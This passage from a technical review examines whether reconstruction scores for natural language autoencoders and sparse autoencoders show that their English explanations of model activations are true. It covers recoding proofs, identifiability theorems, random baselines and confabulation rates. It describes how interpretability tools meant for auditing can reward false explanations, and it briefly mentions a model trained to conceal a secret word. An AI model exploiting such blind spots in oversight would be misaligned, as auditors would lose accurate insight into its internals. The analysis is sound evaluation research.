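Trained VAEs often have fairly high agreement. In five VAEs trained on handwritten digits, agreement averaged 0.770 on encoded images. In one small model from the earlier paper, it rose from 0.245 early in training to 0.980 at the end. Hayashi had to record both numbers for each point to establish these figures. The figures also depend on how the regions are drawn. Across 240 trained VAEs, changing the numbering without changing the model shifted agreement by a median of 0.565.

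Neither numbering of the space is in English, and Hayashi uses "semantics" only for the match between the two numberings. For an NLA, the comparable table would list the true state of each activation beside the state described in its explanation. Auditors can fill in the true state only for claims about the input text.

### Whose meaning?

An inverted message is false in English, but it is less clear whether it is false for the two models that use it. Denamganaï approaches NLAs through the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis. In such a game, a speaker sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a listener who sees only the signal chooses an action. Both win if the action suits the state. According to Denamganaï, Lewis's point was that a signal's only meaning is the convention the two players settle into. With four states and four signals, 24 conventions win every round,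 and the rules favor none of them.

On this view, "angry" is the inverted pair's signal for a calm user, so it is not an error between those two models. It becomes false when a third party reads it as ordinary English. An NLA always has such a third party, because it trains with one reader and then produces explanations for another.

Denamganaï also points out that in NLA training, the listener rebuilds a single target and never has to choose between candidates. If the listener had to pick the right activation from several candidates, the messages would need to draw finer distinctions, but their words still wouldn't have to keep their English meanings. A listener that reverses the relabelling would pick the same activation as before.

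Šekrst and Geld draw a related distinction from the philosopher Paul Grice. Smoke means fire because fire causes it, and that kind of meaning cannot be false. A person who shouts "fire" means it in a second way, and may be wrong. An explanation that carries information about an activation has the first kind of meaning. An auditor who reads the explanation as a report relies on the second kind, which the round trip does not test.

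### The premise that the decoder adapts

The recoding proof replaces D with D∘s⁻¹, so it assumes that the decoder can adapt to whatever code the encoder uses. Without this assumption, the conclusion changes a good deal.

*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) argues that a round trip guarantees truth. A certificate is a formal record that software can check. One network turns it into an explanation, an inverse network rebuilds the certificate from the explanation, and a symbolic verifier compares the two certificates. According to the paper, the cycle "enforces soundness by construction" because if the explanation mentions a state that was not in the certificate, the rebuilt certificate will contain that state and the verifier will penalize the mismatch. This is right if the inverse network reads each statement literally. But if it is trained on the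 first network's explanations, the two networks can end up using "state 5" to mean state 3. The rebuilt certificate is then correct, so the verifier finds no mismatch even though the explanation is false.

Dingeto distinguishes the two situations by scoring explanations separately under the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and under an independent one. In the example with the calm and angry users, an independent reconstructor that decodes the inverted messages literally returns the exact opposite of each activation. Its squared error is 4, while always guessing the mean gives an error of 1, so the FVE is −3. The FVE for the code that inverts only the claims about harm is −1. Both codes have an FVE of 1 with their own reconstructors.

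The reconstructor in an NLA starts out knowing English but keeps adapting to the verbalizer's texts, so its reading of them is only partly tied to what the words ordinarily mean.

### What a literal reader still lets through

Suppose researchers freeze a reconstructor that reads ordinary English. The inverted code now fails, but the score still measures only the distance between the activation and the point where the reconstructor puts the text. A true text and a false one can land at nearly the same point and so get nearly the same score.

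Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with a two-part explanation of a model's state. The first part identifies the state by naming words that activate it, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". These words may be all the reconstructor needs to find the right region of activation space. The second part characterizes the state, or says what it does in the model, by claiming that it is the model's decision to soften bad news. If deleting this second part leaves the reconstruction as good as before, it is an idle clause, and the score does not support it.

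Replacing the idle clause with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class changes the score only by as much as the new wording shifts the reconstructed vector. If that shift is negligible, the true account, the false account and the version with no account at all score the same. An intervention could distinguish the true account from the other two. If the state softens bad news, suppressing it should make the model blunter, which would not follow from either of the other versions.

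Šekrst and Geld accept that real clauses usually have some effect on the reconstruction. They cite an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in an explanation, which moved the reconstruction far enough to alter the model's choices. They reply that the score credits a clause for moving the vector to the right place, whether or not the clause is true. That seems correct, but if most clauses affect the reconstruction, the score can still discourage some false ones. A phrase about social class would probably pull the vector towards unrelated topics and reduce the verbalizer's reward. The falsehoods most likely to remain are those close to the subject. "The model is deciding to hide bad news" uses nearly the same words as the claim about softening it, but the difference is considerable for an auditor.

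Even a reader that takes descriptions literally can reconstruct better from a false one than from a true one. For the word problem about Alice's apples, the false "Sarah gives away marbles" should bring the reconstruction much closer than the true but nearly empty "The text describes something happening". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, they found a noisy tendency for the reconstruction to suffer more from losing a false claim related to the context than from losing an unrelated one.

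The system that produced the marbles, described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, also shows how well false descriptions can identify a state. Chalnev generated descriptions of 1,000 activations and turned each description back into a vector. In 95.7 percent of cases, the nearest of the 1,000 activations was the original. But on arithmetic, the descriptions mostly gave numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 regardless of the answer. In 50 cases with two-digit answers, none of the descriptions gave the exact answer, although a simple classifier trained on the same activations identified the first digit every time. Chalnev concludes that the retrieval result mostly confirms that the cycle works, "not that the descriptions are good". The reconstructor was trained together with the verbalizer, so this is not a pure test of a literal reader, but the descriptions were readable English with ordinary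 factual errors.

### Picking out and explaining

Philosophers of language have long distinguished between picking a thing out and describing it. Šekrst and Geld apply this distinction to an earlier experiment on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. In that experiment, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that an internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

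Two descriptions of that internal state are "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". Gottlob Frege would have said that they have the same reference, Texas, but differ in sense, the way they present it. A reconstructor that recovered only the reference would give both descriptions the same score, although only the one that mentions Dallas shows how the model got from the question to the answer. A real reconstructor would also respond to the wording, as Šekrst and Geld note. Both descriptions are true of Texas, so Frege's distinction accounts for explanations that identify an internal state without explaining it, but it does not by itself account for false ones.

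Saul Kripke argued in his work on naming that a description can fix what a word refers to without giving the word's meaning. The length of a certain stick in Paris once fixed what "one metre" referred to, but "one metre" does not mean "the length of that stick". In the same way, an explanation can identify an activation without establishing what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld compare it to a witness's description that lets the police pick a suspect from a line-up. The description may be good enough for that even if some details are wrong, and it is not evidence of what the suspect did on the night.

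Under Robert Nozick's test, a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. An auditor who believes a characterizing clause because of the reconstruction score fails this test whenever a false clause would have scored just as well.

### The same problem in translation

People who cannot read a foreign language have long checked machine translations by translating them back. A system that copies its input gets a perfect result on this test, because its "Portuguese" is the English sentence unchanged, and so is the translation back into English.

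Errors can also cancel when the system doesn't copy the whole sentence. One early online system translated the English idiom "tit for tat" as "melharuco para o tat", which is nonsense in Portuguese, and then translated that back to "tit for tat". It worked word by word in both directions, so the second translation reversed the first one's mistake. A poor result can mislead too, since a good translation may come back garbled because the back-translation was bad.

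Despite these failures, the test is useful for some systems. Older statistical translators often copied words they could not translate, and their round-trip scores predicted human ratings of the translations poorly. Later research on neural translators, which lack that copying mechanism, found that round-trip scores did help predict translation quality. How well the scores reflect the quality of the intermediate text therefore depends on which shortcuts a system can take, and researchers have to find that out by comparing the scores with judgments of the text itself.

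The verbalizer and reconstructor in an NLA both begin as copies of the target model, so they start with the same associations and can probably use them as a shortcut. If the target model strongly associates one Korean king with a certain dynasty, the verbalizer can name that king when the text mentions only the dynasty, and the reconstructor can work back from the king to the dynasty. Chalnev proposes replacing the reconstructor with a separate generative model of activations, but is not sure this would help.

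### Is plain English too constrained for this?

One objection is that the recoding proof applies to arbitrary symbols, whereas an NLA writes English. Its reconstructor already associates "angry" with the word's usual meaning. Its verbalizer starts from sensible summaries, and the KL penalty discourages drift away from them. To reach an inverted code, both models would have to reverse how they use ordinary words at the same time.

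Against a wholesale inversion, this is a good argument, and the four-state example makes it more precise. Let the verbalizer send the inverted message with probability p and the honest one otherwise, and give it the best possible reconstructor for that mixture. A message now leaves two opposite activations open, with probabilities 1 − p and p. The best answer is their average, and the result is

FVE = (1 − 2p)²

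The honest code (p = 0) and the inverted code (p = 1) both reach an FVE of 1. The FVE is 0.64 at p = 0.1 and 0 halfway between the codes. A pair that starts with honest messages and gradually raises p would have to pass through a stage where its explanations are useless, and training on reconstruction pushes it back toward the honest code.

Experiments indicate that released NLAs have not swapped word meanings throughout English. Lek and colleagues gave explanations from four of them to a language model that had no access to the source text and no part in training. It correctly answered between 79 and 86 percent of classification questions about the source, which would be hard to explain if the words had swapped meanings. Paraphrasing provides weaker evidence. When Denamganaï had an uninvolved model reword the explanations, reconstruction worsened very little. That counts against a private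 code that depends on exact wording, but a pair that used "angry" for calm users would probably treat "furious" the same way and pass the test.

The objection fails for smaller falsehoods. A relabelling can swap two names, two dates or two motives wherever they occur and leave every sentence fluent. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this if the verbalizer assigned both versions equal probability after the warm start. Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 percent of the claims from the same four NLAs that informed an outside reader so well. Using English kept the explanations readable and broadly on topic but did not make most of their claims accurate.

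The valley is also shallow where a detail contributes little to the score. If a detail accounts for 1 percent of the variance and the reconstructor recovers everything else, gradually inverting that detail never takes the FVE below 0.99. The reconstruction objective doesn't push the pair across such a valley, but it does little to prevent a crossing. The valley also holds the pair at a false starting point just as well as at a true one. The warm start teaches the verbalizer another model's guesses about what the target model is thinking. If those guesses are consistently wrong about some motive, the pair can learn to use the wrong word as a reliable signal. Switching to the right word would then bring no gain in reconstruction, and the score would fall slightly during the switch.

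## Do identifiability theorems close the gap?

Recoding is possible because the reconstruction score doesn't restrict which message stands for which state. Statisticians have long studied the closely related problem of whether data determine the hidden variables that produced them. Hidden variables are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, up to named ambiguities such as order or sign. If the variables behind an activation were identifiable, a method that met the assumptions could not produce a false set.

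### A rotation that no data can detect

Suppose an activation h mixes two hidden quantities, s₁ (how angry the user is) and s₂ (how harmful the request is). The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so s = (s₁, s₂) is a standard Gaussian vector. The model mixes them linearly, h = As, where A is a fixed invertible matrix. A researcher sees many values of h and wants to recover A and s.

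Now turn the coordinates by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, u₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

A standard Gaussian looks the same from every angle, so u has exactly the same distribution as s. For any rotation matrix R,

h = As = (AR⁻¹)(Rs)

The matrix AR⁻¹ with the variables Rs therefore fits the data exactly as well as A with s. An autoencoder that stores Rs instead of s rebuilds every activation perfectly. More data would not distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same data.

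But an auditor couldn't use u₁, because it is 1.41 both for a fairly angry user with a fairly harmful request, s = (1, 1), and for a very angry user with a request of average harmfulness, s = (2, 0). Rotating s by 180 degrees gives −s, an inverted code. At most other angles, each new variable mixes the two old ones, so neither "anger" nor "harm" would be a correct name for it.

This ambiguity arises partly because s₁ and s₂ follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions). If they were instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, their values would fill a square. A 45-degree turn would produce a diamond, in which a large u₁ forces u₂ to be close to 0. The new variables would no longer be independent, so a researcher who assumed independence could reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this idea to recover independent variables from linear mixtures, up to order, scale and sign, provided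 at most one of the variables is Gaussian.

### What the main theorems assume

Language models are not linear, and independence is not enough once the mixing can be nonlinear. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved this in 1999 with a construction that works for any continuously distributed data. For two observed quantities x₁ and x₂, it replaces x₁ with its rank, meaning the share of cases with a lower value, and x₂ with its rank among the cases that have the same x₁. Both ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the first gives no information about the second. Together they determine x₁ and x₂, so they are independent "hidden variables" that reconstruct the data perfectly, whatever produced it. Starting from x₂ usually gives a different set that does equally well. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues,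 2026) cites this result as the reason that training an autoencoder on reconstruction alone does not identify the concepts behind its input.

In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar impossibility theorem for generative models, such as VAEs, with two or more independent, continuous hidden variables. For any such model, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution of the hidden variables unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. One such transformation uses ranks to convert each variable into a Gaussian, rotates the Gaussians, and converts them back. The rotation problem therefore returns if the decoder can be nonlinear, whatever the shape of the variables' distributions. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method. They concluded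 that learning such variables without labels requires explicit assumptions about the model and the data.

In 2020, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues supplied one set of assumptions, in which the researcher also observes an auxiliary variable, such as a time or a category, that changes how the hidden variables are distributed. Suppose the conversations come from a general chat service and a complaints line. In general chat, anger and harm both have variance 1. On the complaints line, anger has variance 4 and harm still has variance 1. After the 45-degree turn, u₁ and u₂ are still uncorrelated in general chat, but their correlation on the complaints line is −0.6. A researcher who knows each conversation's source and assumes independence within each group can therefore reject u.

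The full theorem covers nonlinear mixing. It requires that different hidden states produce different data, that the hidden variables are independent given the auxiliary variable, and that their distributions belong to a standard family that includes the Gaussian. The auxiliary variable must also take enough values, with sufficiently different effects. Under these and some further technical conditions, the hidden variables can be recovered up to their order and a separate transformation of each. For a language model, the auxiliary variable might be the topic of the text. But angry users may well make more harmful requests on every topic, and then anger and harmfulness would violate the independence assumption.

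Joshi and colleagues avoid that assumption by working with pairs of texts. In their example, a "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes an "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes the description, colour and texture but not the shape or the object. Their Sparse Shift Autoencoder rebuilds the difference between the two texts' activations as a combination of a few learned shifts.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, the model stores concepts linearly. Second, the concepts that vary between paired texts affect the activation in ways that cannot cancel out, so there can be no more of them than the activation has entries. Third, the observed changes are varied enough to span all combinations of those concepts. Perfect reconstruction then determines the concept changes only up to an invertible matrix, so the recovered changes could be any rotation or other invertible linear mixture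 of the true ones.

Requiring sparsity rules out the blends. If two texts differ only in the user's anger, the true change is (1, 0), which has one nonzero entry, while in the rotated coordinates it is (0.71, −0.71), which has two. Joshi and colleagues prove that any blending raises the average number of nonzero entries. An autoencoder allowed no more nonzero entries on average than the true changes have must therefore recover those changes up to order and scale. The scale factor can be negative, so the sign is also undetermined. This result needs a fourth assumption, that the sizes of the changes vary continuously and no two concepts always change together.

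The theorem sets the limit at the true average number of changes, which researchers working with real text do not know. In practice, Joshi and colleagues also penalize the total size of the changes rather than their number, because gradient-based training cannot optimize a count directly.

### Recovered variables have no names

If all these assumptions hold, the researcher has a variable that follows one concept and nothing else. But the theorem doesn't connect that variable to the word "anger", and a rise in it could mean that the user is calmer. With n variables, there are n! ways to match them to n concepts and 2ⁿ choices of sign, which gives 8 possibilities for two variables and about 2.6 × 10²⁴ for twenty.

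Identifiability still makes naming much easier. Choosing among 2.6 × 10²⁴ possibilities takes 81 bits of information, which a modest set of labelled texts could supply. If the variables were blends of concepts, no assignment of single-concept names would be right, however many labels the researcher collected.

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) discuss this division of labour for concept-based models, in which one stage extracts concepts from an input and a second stage infers the answer from them. They call concepts learned without labels "anonymous", because users have to work out afterwards what each one represents, for instance by comparing them with human annotations. If each learned concept corresponds to exactly one true concept, a standard matching algorithm finds the pairing.

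Unlike all these systems, an NLA has variables with English names from the start. Those names come from the warm start and from what the two models had already learned about English, so the identifiability theorems do not support them.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Concept-based models also show how far a reconstruction penalty helps when it is added to another task. In the main example used by Bortolotti and colleagues, a network predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. It first maps each image to a number, and then a fixed rule adds the numbers and checks the result. A network that maps every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1 always answers correctly. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning a wrong set of concepts that produces the right answers. Similarly, a driving system can confuse pedestrians with red lights without being penalized, because the car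 has to stop for both.

A reconstruction penalty trains the network to rebuild each image from the digit it has predicted and a separate record of the handwriting. If the network labelled 1, 3 and 5 all as "1", the decoder would lack the information to draw the right digit. As long as the network and decoder keep the digit's identity separate from its style, the penalty rules out every assignment that merges two concepts. Only one-to-one assignments remain, and there are at most |G|! of them, where |G| is the number of different concept combinations.

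If a network reads both images in the same way, ten digits with ten possible readings each give 10¹⁰ assignments. To get every answer right, the network must either preserve every digit's parity or flip every digit's parity, which leaves 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 assignments. The reconstruction penalty reduces these to 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800, of which one is correct. In one of the incorrect assignments, the network reads every 3 as 7 and every 7 as 3, and its decoder draws a 3 whenever it receives a 7.

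Predicting the sum itself rules out every wrong assignment, even without a reconstruction penalty. Two images of a 3 must produce the answer 6, so the network must classify each image as 3, and the same argument applies to every other digit. This works because the rule of addition gives "3" a fixed meaning, whatever the network learns.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested both tasks with DeepProbLog, a system that has the correct rule built in. They scored answers and concepts by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect performance. On the sum task, it scored 0.98 for answers and 0.99 for concepts. On the odd-or-even task, it scored 0.99 for answers but only 0.43 for concepts.

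A different system, trained with a reconstruction penalty, scored 0.99 and 0.49 on the odd-or-even task. It almost never merged two digits, as one would expect from the count, but Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to its more flexible second stage. They also found that adding a reconstruction penalty to another model did not improve the concepts, but adding human labels for the concepts did.

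There are many more shortcuts when the model also has to learn the rule. In a version of the odd-or-even task with only a few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues count about 60 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one. An NLA is closer to the learned-rule case, because its reconstructor learns how to interpret the text.

### When a blended feature scores better

Sparsity is also the main assumption behind SAEs. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* shows that it can favour polysemantic features, which mix several concepts, over the monosemantic features that researchers hope for, which stand for one concept each. An SAE trained for accurate reconstruction with few active features may do best by mixing concepts that often occur together.

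Suppose an SAE has room for two features but the text involves three concepts: an angry user, a harmful request and a foreign language. Each concept present adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, at right angles to the others, so every concept the SAE misses or wrongly adds increases the squared error by 1. One feature represents the foreign language. The other can represent harmful requests alone, leaving anger unrepresented, or it can be a joint feature that adds both anger and harm whenever the request is harmful.

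If 60 percent of harmful requests come from angry users, the single-concept feature has an average error of 0.6 on harmful requests, because it misses the anger. The joint feature has an average error of 0.4, because it adds anger to the 40 percent that come from calm users. Both make the same errors on other requests, so the joint feature scores better, even though it adds false information and the single-concept feature only leaves some out.

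The paper proves the general condition for three concepts under simplifying assumptions like those in the example. The condition depends on how often the concepts occur together, not how strongly they are correlated. A broader theorem shows, without such assumptions, that a stricter limit on mixing can never improve the best achievable combination of accuracy and sparsity. The theorem does not quantify how much worse that combination gets, and for some data it may not get worse at all.

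### Planted features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers have tested SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each activation. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data. For each true direction, they measured how close the nearest learned direction was.

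In one version, all the true features occurred equally often. In the other, some were thousands of times as common as others, which is closer to what researchers find in language models.

| Frequency of true features | Type of SAE | Variance explained | True features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | BatchTopK | about 0.67 | 3 of 3,200 |
| Unequal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 0.71 | 7–9% |
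| Unequal | TopK | 0.71 | 43% |

The four types differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. When some features were more common than others, all four types explained the same share of the variance, but one recovered about five times as many true features as the others. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, so a rare feature that mattered to an auditor would probably have been missing.

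TopK also recovered 99.9 percent of the features when frequencies were equal. It allows a fixed number of active features for each activation, while the others enforce sparsity more loosely. Korznikov and colleagues think this leaves less room for alternative solutions. That fits the identifiability theorems, in which a constraint that matches how the data arose can determine the answer. Here the researchers knew the right number of active features because they had chosen it.

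Better reconstruction can even go with worse features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tended to occur together, and some could occur only with a broader one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the activation from small subsets of their features as well as from all of them, found the best features despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one at a time, reconstructed better by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true ones. The two studies rank Matryoshka SAEs differently, so neither ranking is a safe guide to choosing a design for a real model.

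### Random baselines

Researchers can also test a reconstruction score by comparing it with the score of a system that cannot have learned the right features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from the small open model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. With about 160 active features, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 0.85 of the variance. A version with random directions explained 0.58, and one with random rules for when each feature becomes active explained 0.60. A third version, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, explained 0.79.

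Korznikov and colleagues stress how close the third version comes to the ordinary SAE. Its average scores were also close on three other standard tests, which measure how well a language model's descriptions of the features can be used to predict when they are active (0.87 against the ordinary SAE's 0.90), how well a single feature detects a known concept (0.69 against 0.72), and how well editing the features changes one fact without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

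But a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point. In a space of over 2,000 dimensions, that leaves a lot of room for learning, so these directions are not really random. The fully random versions lost about 30 percent of the explained variance. Reconstruction can therefore detect a dictionary with no learned directions, but it is much worse at detecting one whose directions stayed near arbitrary starting points.

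On other data, completely random directions can score well above 0.58. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the same kind of baseline to AlphaEarth, a set of vectors that summarize satellite observations. Choosing 16 of 1,024 random directions explained 0.78 of the variance, while learned directions explained 0.973. Training clearly helped, but a reader who didn't know how well random directions can score would think 0.78 was a respectable result.

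Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained parameters with random numbers. SAEs trained on the resulting activations often had reconstruction scores similar to those for the trained models. The written descriptions of their features were also about as good at predicting when the features would be active, especially in the largest model, though in smaller models the descriptions for the trained version did better.

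The features of a random network cannot reflect learned concepts, but they can still be real features of a simpler kind. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network may pass on the structure of its input text, which an SAE could then describe correctly. One of their measurements showed a difference between random and trained models that the standard scores did not capture. Features of the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

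### Different features, same reconstruction

If the data determined an SAE's features in practice, two well-trained SAEs of the same design should learn the same ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 25 million, the SAE's reconstructions preserved the language model's next-token predictions nearly as well as the reference's reconstructions did. But for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 17 percent of the features closely matched a feature in the reference, compared with 2 percent for 5 million activations and 29 percent for 50 million.

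Looser matches could be misleading. In one pair the matching algorithm made, one feature's description was about cancer, diseases and medical research, while its partner's was about mathematical expressions, code and formatting.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, SAEs trained on more and more data will converge on the same features. One assumption is identifiability itself, and another is that training finds the best solution. The low match rates don't show which assumption fails, or whether 50 million activations is too few. The reference is itself an SAE, so agreement with it would not prove that the features are true.

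The rotation problem may explain some of the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues on SAEs that differ only in their random seed. The features that changed between seeds contributed little to reconstruction, but they lay in small subspaces that recurred across seeds. We would expect this if the data determined a plane but not the axes within it.

### Making the labels do the reconstruction

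An SAE reconstructs an activation from the strengths of its features, without using their written labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether the labels could partly replace these strengths. It replaced the SAE's encoder with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which read a text and a feature's label and predicted whether the feature was active on the last token. If the labels were accurate and precise enough, the SAE's decoder could rebuild the activation from these predictions.

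The SAE had about 131,000 features, of which around 50 were active at a time. Llama found 42 percent of the active ones. It was right about roughly 90 percent of the inactive ones, but the remaining 10 percent amounted to about 13,000 false alarms. The researchers estimate that coherent output would require at least 99.9 percent. When they asked Llama how strongly an active feature responded, its answers correlated at only about 0.2 with the true values. Fully replacing the encoder almost destroyed the performance of the language model that received the reconstructions.

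This comes close to a round trip with a reader that takes words literally, and the labels fail it. Many of the labels may be true but too vague, so the failure does not show that they are false. The choice of reader could also explain the result, since Llama 3.1 is an old model, although a version about nine times as large found only 44 percent of the active features. Whatever the cause, nobody could have told from the SAE's good reconstruction that its labels carried so little of the necessary information.

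### Features can be useful without being true variables

Defenders of SAEs can reply that researchers mostly want features for practical jobs, such as steering a model's behaviour or searching a large body of text, where a feature only has to have the right effect or find the right examples. Tests by Ghosh and colleagues give this reply some support. SAEs trained on little data often did as well as the reference at detecting concepts and at targeted edits, even though most of their features did not closely match the reference's. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

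Even completely random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test, against 0.72 to 0.74 for an ordinary SAE. This supports the defence by suggesting that a feature can be useful for editing without being one of the model's true variables. But it also weakens the defence, because successful editing is then weak evidence that a feature is one of those variables.

A feature that blends two concepts is riskier to use for steering than for search. Turning down u₁ from the rotation example to make a model treat requests as less harmful would also make it treat users as less angry. Joshi and colleagues give this kind of side effect as their reason for wanting identifiable features. An auditor who uses u₁ to search for harmful requests will also get conversations in which a furious user asks for something harmless, but will discover the mistake on reading them.

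## Does the text become truer as reconstruction improves?

False explanations can provably reconstruct well, but only experiments can show how often trained NLAs produce them. NLA training starts from sensible English summaries, so accuracy and reconstruction might improve together. If they do, an auditor could treat a rising FVE as a rough sign that the explanations are becoming truer. Four teams have checked explanations at several points during training. Reconstruction improved in all four studies, but the accuracy of claims about the input text rose in only one (at least early on), stayed level in another and fell in the other two.

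### Evidence that explanations become more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explanations in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. One setting uses multiple-choice questions with a black square beside one option, and the explanation should reveal whether the square marks right or wrong answers. As FVE roughly doubled after the warm start, the NLAs for all three Claude models scored better on these tests.

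Some gains were small. On classification questions about the text, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 percent, so most of this ability came from the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may be absent from the activation, that the test may be noisy, or that some information is hard to put into words. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tests. The target models differ too much for a clean comparison, but an auditor can't rank NLAs for different models by their FVE.

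Bazzani and Mossing found stronger evidence that explanations contain real information about a model's state. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of prose, or an essayist's native language. For almost all 32 phrasings they tried, the model guessed better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. The explanations apparently brought out information that was in the activations but that the model did not use when asked directly.

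All of the researchers' evaluations improved early in training, including the share of claims about the text that were correct. The scores for historical periods and mathematics later fell, but two others kept rising for most of training. These measured how often an explanation revealed a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, and how often it mentioned a concept that the researchers had added to the activations.

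A grader can often pick the right answer from a false sentence, so researchers have to check the claims directly to find out whether explanations become more accurate as reconstruction improves.

### True themes and invented details

A confabulation is a fluent claim that the source text contradicts or does not support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs produced confabulations at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly flat through training while FVE rose.

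To see which claims were wrong, Zhang and Turner ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims and judge whether they were true. For a passage on Korean history, a claim about the theme might be that the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty, a claim about an entity might be that it mentions a figure named Jungjong, and a claim about a detail might be an alleged quotation. Haiku judged 64 percent of the theme claims true, compared with 28 percent of the entity claims and 24 percent of the detail claims. Most of the false claims were at least related to the subject.

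True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur when the researchers ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text. They therefore advise auditors to read explanations for their themes and give more weight to claims that appear at several positions. This is sensible, but recurrence is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. Neighbouring activations come from nearly the same context, so a verbalizer that wrongly associates that context with a certain king may name him every time.

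Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the confabulation rate stayed flat during training. If training on reconstruction directly encouraged confabulation, the rate should have risen. One might also have expected the rate to fall, because deleting a true claim generally hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

The quality of the writing did change, declining steadily through training. This did not surprise the developers, since they had not rewarded good writing. They computed the reward from the logarithm of the reconstruction error. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the text was considerably better written and more coherent at the same FVE, so the score alone did not determine even how readable the explanations were.

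### Three judges for one explanation

Lek and colleagues separate qualities that a single score can blur. They use one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three judges and show each judge only the information it needs for its task.

The utility judge receives the explanation and a question, but not the source text. It answers twelve kinds of classification question, such as topic, sentiment, tense and whether a certain name appears. It also picks the true continuation of the text from ten candidates and predicts whether the model answered the user, refused or asked for clarification.

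The source-support judge reads both the text and the explanation, splits the explanation into separate claims, and labels each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. For supported and contradicted claims, it also quotes the relevant passage. The assertion risk is the share of claims labeled contradicted or unsupported. A third judge reads only the explanation and counts writing defects, such as unfinished sentences, repetition and conflicting statements.

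Lek and colleagues then retrained NLAs with the published recipe on three open models. To check that the explanations conveyed more than the general topic, they paired each source text with a similar text that had a different answer to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" differ on who lent the book. After the warm start, the judge typically gave the correct answer two to three times as much probability with the right explanation as with the explanation of the similar text. Within a few hundred training steps, the ratio was between 3 and 11, depending on the model, so the explanations had clearly become more specific to their activations.

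The explanations had also become less reliable. Lek and colleagues' confabulation index averages the growth in assertion risk and writing defects since the warm start. Across training, the index correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

These correlations make the decline in truthfulness look steeper than it was. Writing defects at least roughly doubled, while assertion risk rose by no more than 11 percentage points from a level already above 65 percent, so the index mostly reflects worse writing. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other. Flow-NLA, the variant with the denoising reward, gained about as much utility while these problems grew much less, so explanations can become more informative without deteriorating as much.

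The absolute levels are more striking than the trend. The table gives results from Lek and colleagues for the four pairs Anthropic released and for their own three. The last column is the share of the explanation's tokens in unsupported or contradicted claims.

| NLA | Classification accuracy | Correct continuation chosen | Assertion risk | Tokens in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
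| Released, Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
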